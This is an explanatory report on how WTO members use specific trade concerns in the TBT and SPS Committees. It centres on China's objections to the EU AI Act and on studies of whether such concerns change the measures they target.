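# WTO specific trade concerns as a way to contest national AI rules

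## How a specific trade concern works

China raised the European Union's draft AI Act in a committee of the World Trade Organization (WTO) in March 2022. No formal dispute followed.

A specific trade concern is an objection to, or question about, another member's measure that a government puts on the agenda of a WTO committee. It is separate from dispute settlement, the WTO's formal legal process. China raised its concern in the Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Committee), where each of the WTO's more than 160 members has a seat. The government that raises a concern is called the raising member, and the one whose measure it questions is called the responding member.

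WTO members routinely raise specific trade concerns in committee. The TBT Committee discussed 79 at its hundredth meeting, on 10–13 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026). A week earlier, members had brought 78 to the Committee on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Committee), which deals with food safety and animal and plant health, though only five of those were new (WTO, 2026).

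### The duties behind a concern

Each committee oversees a treaty, and members raising a concern normally cite the duties in that treaty. The TBT Agreement covers three kinds of instrument. A technical regulation is a mandatory document that sets out product characteristics or related production methods. A standard is a similar document that is approved by a recognised body and is voluntary. Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection or certification that shows a product meets a technical regulation or standard. All three definitions refer to products, and whether an AI system counts as a product is a separate question.

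Article 2 sets out the main duties for technical regulations. A member must treat imports no less favourably than similar domestic goods or similar goods from any other country. Its rule must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective. The treaty's open list of these objectives includes national security, health, safety, the environment and the prevention of deceptive practices. Where a relevant international standard exists, the member must use it as a basis for the rule, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the rule's objective. *Digital trade in the WTO TBT Committee* (Locks, 2023) gives climate, geography and technological problems as examples of reasons for departing from a standard. Article 5 sets parallel duties for conformity assessment.

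None of this forbids strict regulation. Locks, a legal counsellor at the WTO Secretariat, cites both the aim of avoiding discriminatory and unnecessary barriers and members' right to pursue policy objectives at whatever level they consider appropriate. Strictness alone is therefore a weak legal ground for complaint. The member raising the concern needs to claim that the rule discriminates, that a less restrictive rule would achieve the same objective, or that the regulator disregarded a usable international standard.

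The SPS Agreement imposes similar duties and also requires food safety and quarantine measures to rest on scientific evidence and a risk assessment. AI rules have little to do with food safety or quarantine, but the SPS Committee's procedure for specific trade concerns is more developed in one respect, mediation, discussed below.

### From draft measure to agenda

A specific trade concern usually begins with a draft measure. Under Article 2.9, a member must notify a proposed technical regulation that may significantly affect other members' trade if no relevant international standard exists or the draft departs from one. Article 5.6 sets the same rule for conformity assessment procedures. The member sends the notice to the WTO Secretariat, which circulates it, and must do so while the text can still be amended. For urgent problems of safety, health, the environment or national security, a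 member may adopt the measure first and notify it afterwards.

Other members then have time to comment on the draft. The treaty requires only a "reasonable time", but the Committee has recommended at least 60 days and encourages members to allow 90 if they can. The WTO's *Commenting on a TBT Notification* (2024), a guide the Secretariat wrote for national officials, explains these periods and describes how companies take part. Every member must run an enquiry point, an office that answers questions about its technical rules and usually handles comments as well. A firm, trade association or consumer group interested in a foreign draft can send a written comment to its own country's enquiry point, which ideally submits a single comment on behalf of the whole government. Exporters can be short of time because the notice appears in English, French and Spanish, but the draft law often exists only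 in the language of the country that wrote it.

A regulator that receives comments must take them into account but need not adopt any of them. In one example from the WTO guide, Switzerland notified the WTO of stricter energy performance standards for appliances. Two members commented, and Switzerland answered both in writing. It then issued an addendum to its notification explaining how it had considered the comments and summarising its amendments. Many notifications go no further than this kind of exchange.

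If there is no reply, or the reply is unsatisfactory, the guide suggests further comments or bilateral talks, and then a specific trade concern. These earlier steps are good practice but not legally required. Article 13.1 of the TBT Agreement establishes the Committee so that members can consult on any matter relating to the agreement's operation. A government therefore does not need permission to raise a concern or proof that its exporters have lost a sale. It also does not have to wait for a notification. The WTO's *16-18 November 2022 TBT Committee Meeting Annotated Draft Agenda* (2022) lists a Chinese concern about British orders on "designated vendors" without a notification number, and the measure was already final. Of the 24 new concerns on that agenda, nine addressed proposed measures, nine addressed final ones, and the other six entries do not specify.

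The Committee sets deadlines for submitting documents, but not for answering concerns. Members enter concerns in eAgenda, a password-protected platform where they can also support or withdraw a concern, according to the WTO's *eAgenda* presentation. For the November 2022 meeting, the platform opened on 27 September and closed to new concerns on 27 October, 20 days before the meeting. The Secretariat circulated the full list on 1 November, 15 days before the meeting, and encouraged raising members to upload their statements by 11 November and responding members by 15 November. A responding member might therefore have had four days to respond to the text of an objection, though it would have known about the concern for two weeks.

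### In the room and afterwards

Only governments can speak about a concern. The chair calls first on the members raising it and then on those that support them, and the responding member replies. Observer organisations have a separate agenda item for reporting on their own work. Companies have no standing, but officials often raise concerns on behalf of their firms (Bertelsmann Stiftung, 2020). A firm that objects to a foreign rule must first persuade a government that the objection is worth raising publicly.

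Many members can back the same concern. In November 2022, thirteen governments, including Kenya, Paraguay, the United States and China, backed a concern about EU limits on residues of two insecticides. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, points out that other members can join only on the complaining side, which makes the exchange somewhat like a lawsuit, although some scholars compare it to multilateral mediation.

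Lachmann also distinguishes procedural statements from substantive ones. In a procedural statement, a member complains that another failed to notify a measure, gave too little time, or has not explained a term. In November 2022, for example, India complained that Brazil had issued 67 notifications on chemical and pharmaceutical products in six months without adequate time to respond. In a substantive statement, a member alleges that a measure discriminates or restricts trade too much. Most of the concerns about digital products that Lachmann examined mix the two, which are hard to tell apart in practice because a diplomat can phrase an accusation of breach as a polite request for clarification.

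The meeting leaves little time for negotiation. In November 2026 the Committee spent the first day on sessions about standards and 3D printing. Even if it had spent all of the other three days on its 79 concerns, at six hours a day, each would have had less than 14 minutes. Delegations mostly read out their positions, so any bargaining has to happen outside the meeting, in capitals or between delegations.

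The meeting produces a record. After the November 2022 session, members had until 21 November to upload final statements, and the Secretariat planned to circulate the minutes by the end of January. A delegate's spoken words are the definitive version unless the delegate asks, when taking the floor, for the full written text to go into the minutes. The minutes of TBT Committee meetings are public, so any company, journalist or third government can read an objection that began as a private letter between two ministries.

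A member that is still unhappy after raising a concern can raise it again at later meetings, as many times as it wants. Japan and the EU had already raised one concern about Chinese rules on information security products 35 times when it appeared on the November 2022 agenda. A member can also take its complaint to the Council for Trade in Goods, the body to which the TBT Committee reports. Nobody rules a concern closed. Members may report that they have settled it, but more often it stops appearing on the agenda, and it is seldom clear from the minutes whether the member that raised it won something or gave up.

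### Compared with dispute settlement

Dispute settlement starts in a similar way, with one government telling another that its measure looks unlawful. From there the two procedures diverge.

| | Specific trade concern | Dispute settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Opening step | A member lists the concern 20 days before a committee meeting | A member requests consultations, and the other must reply within 10 days |
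| If talks fail | The member may raise the concern again at the next meeting | After 60 days the complainant may ask for a panel, which the respondent can block only once |
| Other members | Any member may speak in support | Members with a substantial interest may join as third parties |
| Who decides | Nobody | A panel, normally of three people |
| Result | Statements in the minutes | A report with legal findings, binding on the parties once adopted |
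| If the measure stays in place | No legal consequence | Compensation, or trade retaliation with the WTO's authorisation |

A government does not have to raise a specific trade concern before starting a dispute, but in practice it usually does. Lachmann counts 57 disputes that involved the TBT Agreement, of which 11 led to findings under it. All 11 had also been the subject of a specific trade concern, although in one case the concern was raised after the dispute had begun. Holzer (2018), in *Addressing Tensions and Avoiding Disputes*, found that most concerns leave the agenda without becoming disputes.

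The right-hand column also describes the system as designed, but its appeal stage no longer works. Either party may appeal a panel report to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal that needs three members to hear a case. The United States blocked new appointments, and in December 2019 the number of members fell below three. Since then, a government that loses before a panel has been able to appeal to a tribunal that cannot hear the case, and the panel report is not binding while the appeal is pending.

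With the Appellate Body no longer working, a responding member has less reason to fear that an objection it ignores will end in a binding ruling, which weakens the raising member's position. But the committees still meet, and a government with a grievance may use them more as a result. Lachmann reports that members have voiced concerns more often since the Appellate Body stopped working. This is weak evidence that concerns are replacing lawsuits, because members have also notified more regulations. By Lachmann's figures, the TBT Committee had received about 15,000 notifications and 350 concerns by mid-2012, or one concern for every 43 notifications. Between then and late 2025, it received some 46,000 more notifications and 536 more concerns, or one for every 86.

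China could still have obtained a binding decision in a case against the EU over the AI Act, because both belong to a 2020 interim arrangement whose participants send appeals to arbitration. The paralysis of the WTO's Appellate Body therefore explains little about why China did not bring one. The United States is outside the arrangement, so an American case would be at far greater risk of an appeal that is never decided.

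In 2014 the SPS Committee created a mediation option between raising a concern and filing a formal dispute. The WTO (2021), in a compilation of the committee's major decisions, lists it as a procedure to "encourage and facilitate the resolution" of specific sanitary or phytosanitary issues (document G/SPS/61). Two members that disagree about a measure can ask a third person, such as the committee's chair, to help them find a solution. This gives them a neutral party whose job is to move the talks along, which an ordinary concern lacks. The facilitator issues no ruling, and both members have to consent, so the member raising the concern cannot compel a reluctant respondent to take part. The TBT Committee has no equivalent procedure.

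### Whether this is soft law

Lawyers use the term soft law for norms and procedures that influence conduct without producing a binding decision, and it accurately describes the outcome of a trade concern. The Committee cannot order the EU to change any part of the AI Act, and a concern supported by thirteen members has no more legal force than one supported by a single member.

The label fits the grounds of a concern much less well. A member that invokes Article 2.2 is relying on treaty law, which binds the respondent whether or not anyone raises a concern. Some of the discussion is also compulsory. Article 2.5 obliges a member to explain the justification for a technical regulation if asked by another member whose trade it may significantly affect, and Article 2.9.4 obliges it to discuss written comments on request and take the results into account. Lachmann accordingly describes the TBT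 and SPS Committees as combining two roles, with members examining each other's compliance with binding commitments and also exchanging views as technical experts.

The TBT Committee's recommendations are not binding by themselves, but they can affect how the treaty is interpreted. A member that allows 45 days for comments instead of the recommended 60 does not breach the treaty by that alone, but the recommendation helps define what the treaty means by "reasonable time". In 2012, in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over dolphin-safe labels on tuna, the Appellate Body relied on a TBT Committee decision about how international standards should be developed, and treated it as an agreement among members on the meaning of the treaty.

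An individual concern does not become binding, however often a member repeats it. The responding member can meet every duty the procedure imposes by explaining and discussing its measure, without changing it, even though the measure may still breach Article 2.2.

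## The EU AI Act in the TBT Committee

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU notified the draft to the TBT Committee on 11 November 2021 as document G/TBT/N/EU/850. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept amending the text for another two years, so an objection from outside the EU could still have changed it.

### The notification and the concern

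Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, summarises what the EU told other members about the draft. It applied to AI systems that posed certain risks, whether standalone or built into a physical product, and the obligations increased with the risk. The EU proposed to ban a few uses, such as manipulating people's behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, would have to assess risks, keep logs and documentation, arrange human oversight and complete a conformity assessment. The main duty for chatbots was to tell people they were dealing with a machine. The binding rules did not cover most other systems.

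In its notification, the EU described the rules as "the minimum necessary requirements to protect the safety and fundamental rights of persons". This wording fits the TBT Agreement, which forbids technical regulations that are more trade-restrictive than necessary. The EU listed four objectives: preventing deceptive practices and protecting consumers, protecting human health or safety, quality requirements, and harmonisation. The list omits fundamental rights, although protecting them is a large part of the Act's purpose. Preventing deceptive practices and protecting human health or safety are among the legitimate objectives the agreement names, which Azevedo argues could help the EU in a dispute. A technical regulation that pursues a named objective and accords with international standards is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

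China raised its concern, number 736 in the WTO's database, in March 2022, four months after the notification. It made eight points, according to Lachmann. China raised the concern again in July, according to the WTO's *Annotated Draft Agenda* (2022) for November. The WTO's list for June 2023 shows four earlier occasions, so June was due to be the fifth meeting in a row. By March 2024 the concern was off the list. China may have stopped raising it because EU negotiators had reached political agreement on the final text in December 2023, which left little to influence.

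China was the only member listed as raising or supporting the concern about the AI Act for the November 2022 and June 2023 meetings. The lists record what delegations planned before each meeting, so they would miss a delegate who spoke unannounced. Other members did join China in concerns about other EU product rules. On the June 2023 list, the United States, China and Japan all raised the EU's rules on medical devices, with Australia in support. South Korea supported a complaint by China and Russia about the EU's batteries regulation.

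### China's objections and the EU's replies

Lachmann and Azevedo, who both worked from the Committee's records, describe four of China's objections in some detail.

In March and July 2022, China asked the EU to narrow its definition of an "AI system", which China considered too broad. The EU replied that it had kept the definition as technology-neutral as possible so that the law would still apply as products changed. It also said the wording built on the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries whose AI principles many governments have adopted. China later dropped the request.

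The draft also gave market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, access to a system's source code. China asked the EU to delete this power, and the EU declined. It said an authority would need to make a reasoned request and could get access only if necessary to check that a high-risk system complied. In the EU's view, this balanced intellectual property against safety and was consistent with its international agreements.

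Azevedo dates the objections on conformity assessment and penalties to November 2022 and the meetings of 2023, though Lachmann finds a request to change the penalties in the minutes for March 2022. Azevedo reports the complaint about conformity assessment only in general terms, so it is less clear what China wanted changed there. The EU answered that providers would follow the assessment required under the relevant legal acts. This is nearly the wording of Article 43(3) of the draft, under which AI in products such as machinery and medical devices goes through the checks required by existing safety laws. China also thought the penalties disproportionate, and the EU replied that it had modelled them on earlier legislation such as its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

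In earlier digital concerns, governments sometimes argued that the measure lay outside the TBT Agreement. The EU did not deny that the Committee could discuss AI, and Lachmann cites the AI Act as a sign that governments no longer make that argument.

### The draft and the adopted Act

The EU adopted the Act in 2024. On the four points China raised, the text changed as follows.

| Point | Draft of 2021 | Act as adopted in 2024 | Movement relative to China's request |
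|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Software made with any technique on a list running from machine learning to statistical and search methods | A machine-based system, with some autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs | Towards |
| Source code | Access on a reasoned request, where necessary to assess a high-risk system | The same, but only once tests and documents have proved insufficient; a new power for the Commission over general-purpose models | Towards for high-risk systems, away for general-purpose models |
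| Conformity assessment | Self-assessment for most high-risk uses; existing procedures for products under safety law | The same routes, though some systems can now escape the high-risk category | Almost none |
| Maximum fines (the higher figure applies to most companies) | €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover; lower tiers of 4% and 2% | €35 million or 7%; lower tiers of 3% and 1% | Away at the top, towards below |

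The definition is narrower than it was. Using a statistical method is no longer enough to make a program an AI system, and the Act's recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people. Lachmann argues instead that the definition stayed broad and that the change was hardly responsive to China. This argument relies on a 2023 article by Kazim and colleagues about an earlier compromise text, which cannot establish what the adopted wording covers. The definition still covers essentially all machine learning, so the disagreement is only about borderline software.

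There is little sign that China influenced this change. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, proposed a tighter definition in late November 2021, more than three months before China first spoke. The adopted wording closely follows a definition that the OECD revised in November 2023, and China is not an OECD member. The EU had been citing the OECD since its first reply, so the legislators in effect moved closer to the text the EU had used in its defense.

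China is more likely to have influenced the rules on source code, at least judging by timing. The Council made access to source code a last resort in its negotiating position of December 2022, after China had raised the matter at the Committee. But European software companies also wanted to keep their code secret, and their governments had votes in the Council. In June 2023, Parliament proposed access to trained models instead of source code. The final text follows the Council for high-risk systems. It also lets the Commission request access, including to source code, when it evaluates general-purpose models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. The 2021 draft had no separate rules for those models, so a Chinese developer of one could face a request that was not provided for when China complained.

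The final Act raised the top fine to 7% of turnover, as Parliament had asked, moving it further above the 4% maximum in the GDPR, which the EU had cited as its model. It lowered the rates for lesser breaches and moved poor data governance from the top tier to the middle one. For small companies, the maximum is now the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover, instead of the higher. A government that thought the penalties disproportionate would welcome most of these changes, but not the higher top rate.

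The Act keeps the draft's routes for conformity assessment, but fewer systems may have to follow them because a provider can now argue that a system in a listed field, such as hiring, poses no significant risk. Parliament and the Council arrived at that exemption while negotiating how many systems to classify as high-risk.

Neither Lachmann nor Azevedo identifies an amendment that the EU attributed to the Committee. The EU's own legislative process is enough to explain each of the changes above, and the order of events supports that explanation for the definition. This does not prove that China had no effect, since an official in Brussels could have raised a point from Geneva in a drafting meeting without any record of it in either place. But the only evidence for such an effect is a coincidence of timing on source code.

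### Clarification, but no negotiation

Azevedo calls the discussions superficial. They touched on important questions, but the records contain "no deep discussions on the merits or proposal of technical solutions". Lachmann agrees and mainly blames the form of the EU's answers, which explained the draft to others but took no input from them. China's list of points got shorter over time, but Lachmann warns against treating this as evidence of a dialogue.

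The EU's reply to China on conformity assessment closely repeated the draft Act, and its reply on source code pointed to conditions already in the draft. Exporters could learn something from these answers, for instance that an authority must give reasons before asking for source code, but the EU made China no offer and suggested no alternative wording. In these accounts, China did not propose a technical solution either, such as a way to test a system without access to its source code.

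The two verdicts are not fully independent, since Lachmann quotes Azevedo and both rely on the public record. If the EU and China did bargain over the AI Act in private, the minutes would not show it. Lachmann doubts that bilateral meetings would have gone better, because the EU was politically committed to the Act. It had spent years preparing the Act and presented it as central to a European approach to technology based on values such as privacy and trustworthiness. A government is unlikely to rewrite such a law because a rival objects in a technical committee.

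Lachmann also suggests that a complainant might stop short of a formal dispute because it does not want a ruling against measures it may wish to use itself. This explanation fits China better than the paralysis of the Appellate Body does. China also regulates AI, and a precedent against the EU's rules on testing or access to code could be used against Chinese ones. The motive is plausible, but no statement from Beijing confirms it.

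### The United States

American companies sell much of the AI that Europeans use, so the United States had at least as much reason as China to object. By mid-2025 it had not raised a concern about the AI Act. Lachmann counts 16 concerns about digital products in which the EU had to respond. China raised 14 of them. The United States raised two, one in 2000 about a standard for electromagnetic compatibility and one about event data recorders in heavy vehicles.

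The United States took its objections directly to the EU instead. In October 2022 the news site Euractiv reported that the United States had sent an unofficial paper to officials in Brussels and some EU capitals, asking for a narrower definition of AI and lighter treatment of general-purpose systems. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose its draft code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets out how developers can comply with the Act.

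China and the United States both wanted a narrower definition, and the United States, which has closer ties to the EU, asked for it privately in the 2022 paper. If outside pressure did help to narrow the text, that paper is at least as likely to have been the source as China's statement in Geneva.

### Other AI measures and later concerns

Besides the AI Act, Azevedo found that Kenya had notified a code of practice for AI applications (G/TBT/N/KEN/1604). Governments use the notification form to state which products a measure covers. The EU chose "information technology" from a classification of standards, while Kenya chose the customs heading for electrical machinery. Neither category was made for AI, and members seem to pick the closest match. The choice affects who notices a draft, because exporters often search for notifications by product code.

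The Committee has also discussed AI in sessions not aimed at any one member's law. In June 2023, the same month that China's concern was on the agenda for the fifth time, it held a session on regulating intangible digital products. eTrade for all's *Members discuss cybersecurity, intangible digital products, raise over 60 trade concerns* reports that one difficulty raised was that the properties of such products change as they evolve. A session in November 2025 covered standards for critical and emerging technologies, including AI, according to Lachmann.

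China, meanwhile, kept objecting to related EU measures. In November 2022 it raised a new concern, again alone, about the approval of automated driving systems for fully automated vehicles. In June 2023 it objected to proposed cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, which include most connected devices. The WTO's list for March 2024 no longer included the AI Act, but it shows China continuing its complaint about the cybersecurity requirements and adding another about a European cybersecurity certification scheme.

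Cybersecurity was still at issue in 2026, when the EU was revising its Cybersecurity Act. *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act* (Feng, 2026) reported in May that China had told the WTO that the revision risked breaking WTO rules. In early June China took the complaint to the Council for Trade in Services. *WTO: China slams EU's revised Cybersecurity Act* (Kanth, 2026) reported that China accused the EU of planning to label certain countries a cybersecurity concern on the basis of "non-technical risks". China's 2022 objection to the AI Act concerned rules that would apply to every provider, including European ones, whereas the revised Cybersecurity Act would let the EU single out suppliers by country.

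## What studies show about the effects of trade concerns

The AI Act is one case, and only the timing of an amendment on source code suggests that China changed it. Members have raised more than 1,500 concerns in the TBT and SPS Committees since 1995, which should be enough to tell whether raising one usually achieves anything. Researchers have studied governments' own reports of how concerns ended, counted how many became disputes, and read the minutes closely. None of this work compares measures that drew a concern with similar measures that did not, so nobody can say how much of an outcome the concern caused.

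### What governments report

The WTO records which trade concerns its members consider settled. The table covers the two committees and the Council for Trade in Goods (Goods Council), which also hears trade concerns.

| Body | Concerns | Resolved | Partly resolved | Share fully or partly resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPS Committee, November 2026 | 640 | 326 | 75 | 63% |
| Goods Council, October 2026 | 241 | 46 | 39 | 35% |
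| TBT Committee, late 2025 | 886 | 12 | 13 | 3% |

The SPS figures come from the WTO's report on the SPS Committee's November meeting, and the Goods Council figures from the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026). Lachmann took the TBT figures from the WTO's database.

The SPS Committee appears about twenty times as successful as the TBT Committee, probably because the Secretariat asks members whether their SPS concerns have been resolved. In 2026 it contacted 39 members about SPS concerns they had not raised since November 2024. Twenty-five replied, and from their answers the Secretariat recorded 55 more concerns as resolved and 19 as partly resolved. Lachmann had counted 271 resolved SPS concerns a year earlier, so these enquiries account for the whole rise to 326. Some of the 55 may have ended years earlier. Holzer notes that members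 do not report on the status of their concerns in the TBT Committee. They sometimes volunteer news of progress, though, and according to the WTO they did so for three concerns at the November 2026 meeting, including one about Indonesia's halal law.

The Goods Council's figures depend just as much on method. Its first report, described in the WTO's *Members welcome progress on trade concerns, how to improve notifications* (2025), listed nearly half of all concerns as fully or partly resolved. Lachmann gives the numbers as 28 resolved and 69 partly resolved. A year later the total had fallen from 97 to 85, or 35% of concerns. The obvious reason is that the Council had since decided to rely only on what the raising members reported. The other 156 concerns include both those that members called unresolved and those on which they gave no information, so the remaining 65% is not a failure rate.

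These records give a minimum count of resolved concerns. In 326 cases, a government that had complained about a food safety or quarantine measure later told the WTO that the problem was over, and it had little reason to make the other side look good. The records do not show why the problems ended. The regulator may have amended the rule, or exporters may have learned to comply with it. Many SPS concerns also have a natural end point. For example, one raised for the first time in November 2026 was about Japan's delay in approving beef from Paraguay, and it will be resolved if Japan approves the beef. A complaint that a law like the AI Act defines its subject too broadly has no such end point, so a high resolution rate for SPS concerns would be a poor guide to AI rules even if the reporting were complete.

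### How many concerns become disputes

In *In the Shadow of the DSU*, Horn, Mavroidis and Wijkström (2013) argued against judging the WTO's handling of trade conflict only by formal disputes, which the DSU governs. They found that the overwhelming majority of concerns in both committees never became disputes, and concluded that committee work appears to help defuse friction.

Holzer found that members raised 548 concerns in the TBT Committee between 1995 and 2017, and that 15 of them, under 3%, led to disputes. Those 15 produced 20 separate cases, because several governments can sue over the same measure, as five did over Australia's plain packaging for tobacco. Governments filed 54 disputes involving the TBT Agreement in the same period, so in nearly two-thirds of them nobody had first raised a concern in the Committee. Raising a concern first is much more common in the few disputes that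 end in findings under the agreement.

Holzer also interviewed delegates, sat in on meetings and examined the concerns that escalated. The length of the discussion had no visible effect on whether a concern escalated. Indonesia took the United States to dispute settlement over a ban on clove cigarettes after two rounds of discussion in the Committee, while members had discussed American country-of-origin labels for seven years before Canada and Mexico sued. The escalated concerns all involved an alleged breach of the treaty and a real barrier to trade. In some, such as the one about asbestos, the responding member had public backing for a ban and would not give it up. Others were part of a wider political quarrel, like the one between Russia and Ukraine, or involved talks that never really started.

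Cássehgari Possada, Ganne and Piermartini (2022), in *The Role of WTO Committees through the Lens of Specific Trade Concerns*, classified 555 TBT concerns from 1995 to 2018 by what the raising member wanted. According to their 2020 working paper, members only sought information in 16% of concerns, only challenged compliance with the treaty in 24%, and did both in 60%. Nearly a third of all concerns were about measures that the responding member had not notified, so raising them brought those measures to other members' attention. This is the best-supported benefit in the literature because demonstrating it doesn't require guessing what the regulator did next.

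The same paper found that concerns raised about drafts were less likely to become disputes than concerns about measures already adopted. It interprets this as a sign that early discussion prevents conflict, and recommends using the procedure systematically at the draft stage. Early discussion may well help, but the difference would appear even if it achieved nothing. A draft can change or be dropped for domestic reasons before there is an adopted measure to dispute, and a member that waits until a law is in force may be the one with real losses.

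Santana and Dobhal (2024), in *Canary in a coal mine*, counted members' interventions in the Goods Council instead of concerns, and found that governments increasingly use the Council to manage trade tensions despite the Appellate Body impasse. In a 2025 follow-up, which Lachmann summarises, they reported that 52 of the Council's 220 concerns up to October 2024 (24%) had escalated into disputes, compared with under 3% in Holzer's TBT sample. The Council takes up subjects well beyond product rules, and governments also turn to it when a technical committee has not satisfied them. A low rate in the TBT Committee may therefore reflect the kind of complaint raised there more than how well the Committee handles it.

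Holzer nevertheless concludes from the small number of disputes that the procedure resolves tensions effectively. This does not follow, because some of Holzer's own cases remained unresolved without becoming disputes. Members complained about India's certification rules for tyres at 33 meetings from 2006 and were still asking for changes twelve years later. No dispute followed, so the case counts as a conflict that the procedure kept out of court, even though it was not settled. Holzer lists 26 concerns that ran for more than five years without a dispute. Suing is also expensive. By one estimate that Holzer cites, starting a case costs $500,000 on average, and legal fees can reach $10 million. Many governments would not pay that to challenge a labelling rule, even if there were no committee to hear their concerns.

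### Two years of silence

To estimate how many concerns had been resolved, Horn and colleagues assumed, as Holzer describes the method, that a concern was resolved if nobody raised it at six consecutive meetings (two years). They called a concern "serious" if members had raised it at three or more meetings, and roughly half of the serious ones could be presumed resolved. Lachmann quotes them as calling the cutoff "an arbitrary decision".

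China's concern about the AI Act, for example, counts as serious by this definition because China had put it on the agenda for five meetings by June 2023. It was off the agenda by March 2024. Even if China last raised it in November 2023, six meetings had passed by the end of 2025, so it also counts as resolved by the parties unless China has raised it since.

The EU passed the Act with little sign of having adjusted it for China, and there is no record of China declaring itself satisfied. None of the 25 TBT concerns officially listed as resolved or partly resolved is digital. The rule would produce the same result whether the EU had granted everything China asked for or nothing.

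The rule also counts other unresolved concerns as resolved. In its last statement on an EU proposal about radio equipment, in November 2022, the United States complained that its comments on international standards "were not taken into account". After two years without a further statement, the concern counts as resolved. Members sometimes revive concerns after long gaps. They returned to Chinese testing rules for medical devices after six years, and in March 2025 China again raised a concern about Indian telecommunications testing that had been inactive since 2021. The rule can be used to sort several hundred concerns roughly, but for any single concern, the text of the measure and the last statements in the minutes are much better evidence.

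### What members say about digital products

Lachmann's study covers 47 TBT concerns about the intangible side of products, up to mid-2025. The WTO's database labelled 28 of them as about cybersecurity, AI or the Internet of Things. Lachmann found the other 19 by searching for keywords and examining the measures, and left out complaints that were only about matters such as the location of testing laboratories. More than half of the 47 date from 2020 or later.

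China had to answer 19 of these 47 concerns, the EU 16 and the United States only three. The United States raised 25, China 21, the EU 18 and Japan 17; these numbers overlap because members often raise a concern jointly. Only one concern, a South Korean complaint about Russian vehicle rules, did not involve China, the EU or the United States. Smaller developing countries hardly appear. The findings therefore describe disagreements between large powers and may not apply to a concern about, for instance, Kenya's code of practice for AI.

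Since 2015 members have moved from asking for information towards challenging the substance of measures, and the exchanges have become more repetitive. At the June 2018 meeting, members discussing three concerns about Chinese cybersecurity rules mostly referred back to their statements from the previous meeting. But in other exchanges, members repeatedly acknowledged constructive responses from Viet Nam on its cybersecurity measures, and the United States thanked China for clarifying rules on wireless charging, although some other US points remained open.

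Holzer's account of escalation identifies several conditions, drawn from concerns that had escalated: political tension, a government committed to its measure, and superficial talks. Lachmann finds much the same conditions in the digital concerns, yet none of the 47 has become a dispute. Since the conditions can all be present for years without a dispute, they cannot be used to predict one.

Lachmann calls the approach impressionistic, and it does depend on one reader's judgement of official statements. The minutes can reliably show only whether the public exchange progressed, and in most of the prominent digital cases it did not.

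### China's Cybersecurity Law and its insurance rules

Members have complained about China's Cybersecurity Law since 2017. By the end of November 2025 they had raised this concern 26 times and a related one about encryption law 27 times. With three meetings a year, they raised each at almost every meeting. They also raised a concern about the measures for carrying out cybersecurity reviews 18 times before stopping in 2023. Lachmann finds no sign in these discussions that China was willing to adapt its measures.

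Over the same years members also objected to draft Chinese rules on information technology in the insurance industry. China resisted the discussion in 2016 and 2017, arguing that requirements on where data must be stored and on sending it abroad fell outside the scope of the TBT Agreement, and that it had notified the rules only "to show good will". In February 2020 it told the Committee that it had abandoned the draft rules.

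The withdrawal is about as good a result as the procedure can produce for a member raising a concern, and it came from China, which made no concessions on the Cybersecurity Law. But the only evidence that the Committee's discussions contributed is that the rules were gone three years after members objected. China had merged its insurance and banking regulators in 2018, and the draft may have been lost in the reorganisation. The Cybersecurity Law had also taken effect by then and may have made separate rules for insurers less necessary. Stronger evidence would be a Chinese official linking the withdrawal to the concern, or similar drafts surviving when no foreign government objected.

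The contrast is better evidence of the conditions for success than of its cause. The subject and forum were similar, and members pressed their case on the Cybersecurity Law for longer. The clearest difference is in what China had at stake. The Cybersecurity Law was a national security law that had grown out of proposals from the 2000s, while the other measure was a sectoral rule that mattered to few people outside the industry. If trade concerns do have an effect, it is more likely to be found in sectoral rules of that kind. The AI Act, which the EU presented as a flagship, is much closer to the Cybersecurity Law.

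### REACH

WTO members raised concerns about REACH, the EU's regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, at 37 TBT meetings between 2003 and 2017. Thirty-four members took part, whereas China was the only one to object to the EU's AI Act in 2022. If outside objections could change a major EU law, they had a far better chance with REACH.

Holzer concludes that the discussions influenced the regulation's final design while the EU was drafting it between 2004 and 2006. Gruszczynski, in a 2013 chapter on the case cited by Lachmann, gives the Committee less credit, concluding that it contributed at most to amendments "limited primarily to secondary and technical issues" and that the EU's internal process played the most prominent role. The two accounts are compatible, since a technical amendment still influences the design. Gruszczynski's is more useful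 for the AI Act because it weighs the Committee's influence against other pressures on the legislators and allows for effects as modest as a procedural condition on access to source code.

Concerns about other products show a similar pattern. Twelve members objected to Chile's warning labels for sugary, salty and fatty foods at eleven consecutive meetings from 2013 to 2016. Chile went ahead with the labels, but according to Holzer the discussions influenced their final design and helped extend the time for introducing them to several years. The Committee discussions were not the only pressure on Chile, since food companies were also lobbying it directly and threatening to sue. India modified its tyre scheme several times and repeatedly postponed it. In these cases the measure stayed in place, but its details changed and exporters got more time to comply, and an extra two years can be worth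 a good deal to them.

### Whether repetition achieves anything

Respondents find the repetition tiresome, and some members, including the EU, have called the committees' way of working inefficient. If a delegation reads out the same objection for the twentieth time and receives the same answer, it is unclear whether either side has gained anything.

Bohnenberger's 2021 study of WTO committee practice offers a reply that Lachmann takes up. Repeating a concern maintains "justification pressure": the responding member has to keep defending its measure in front of the other members, and nobody can take the complainant's silence for consent. This requires a tiny fraction of the resources a dispute would. Bohnenberger also allows that governments may repeat concerns to show their own industries that they are doing something.

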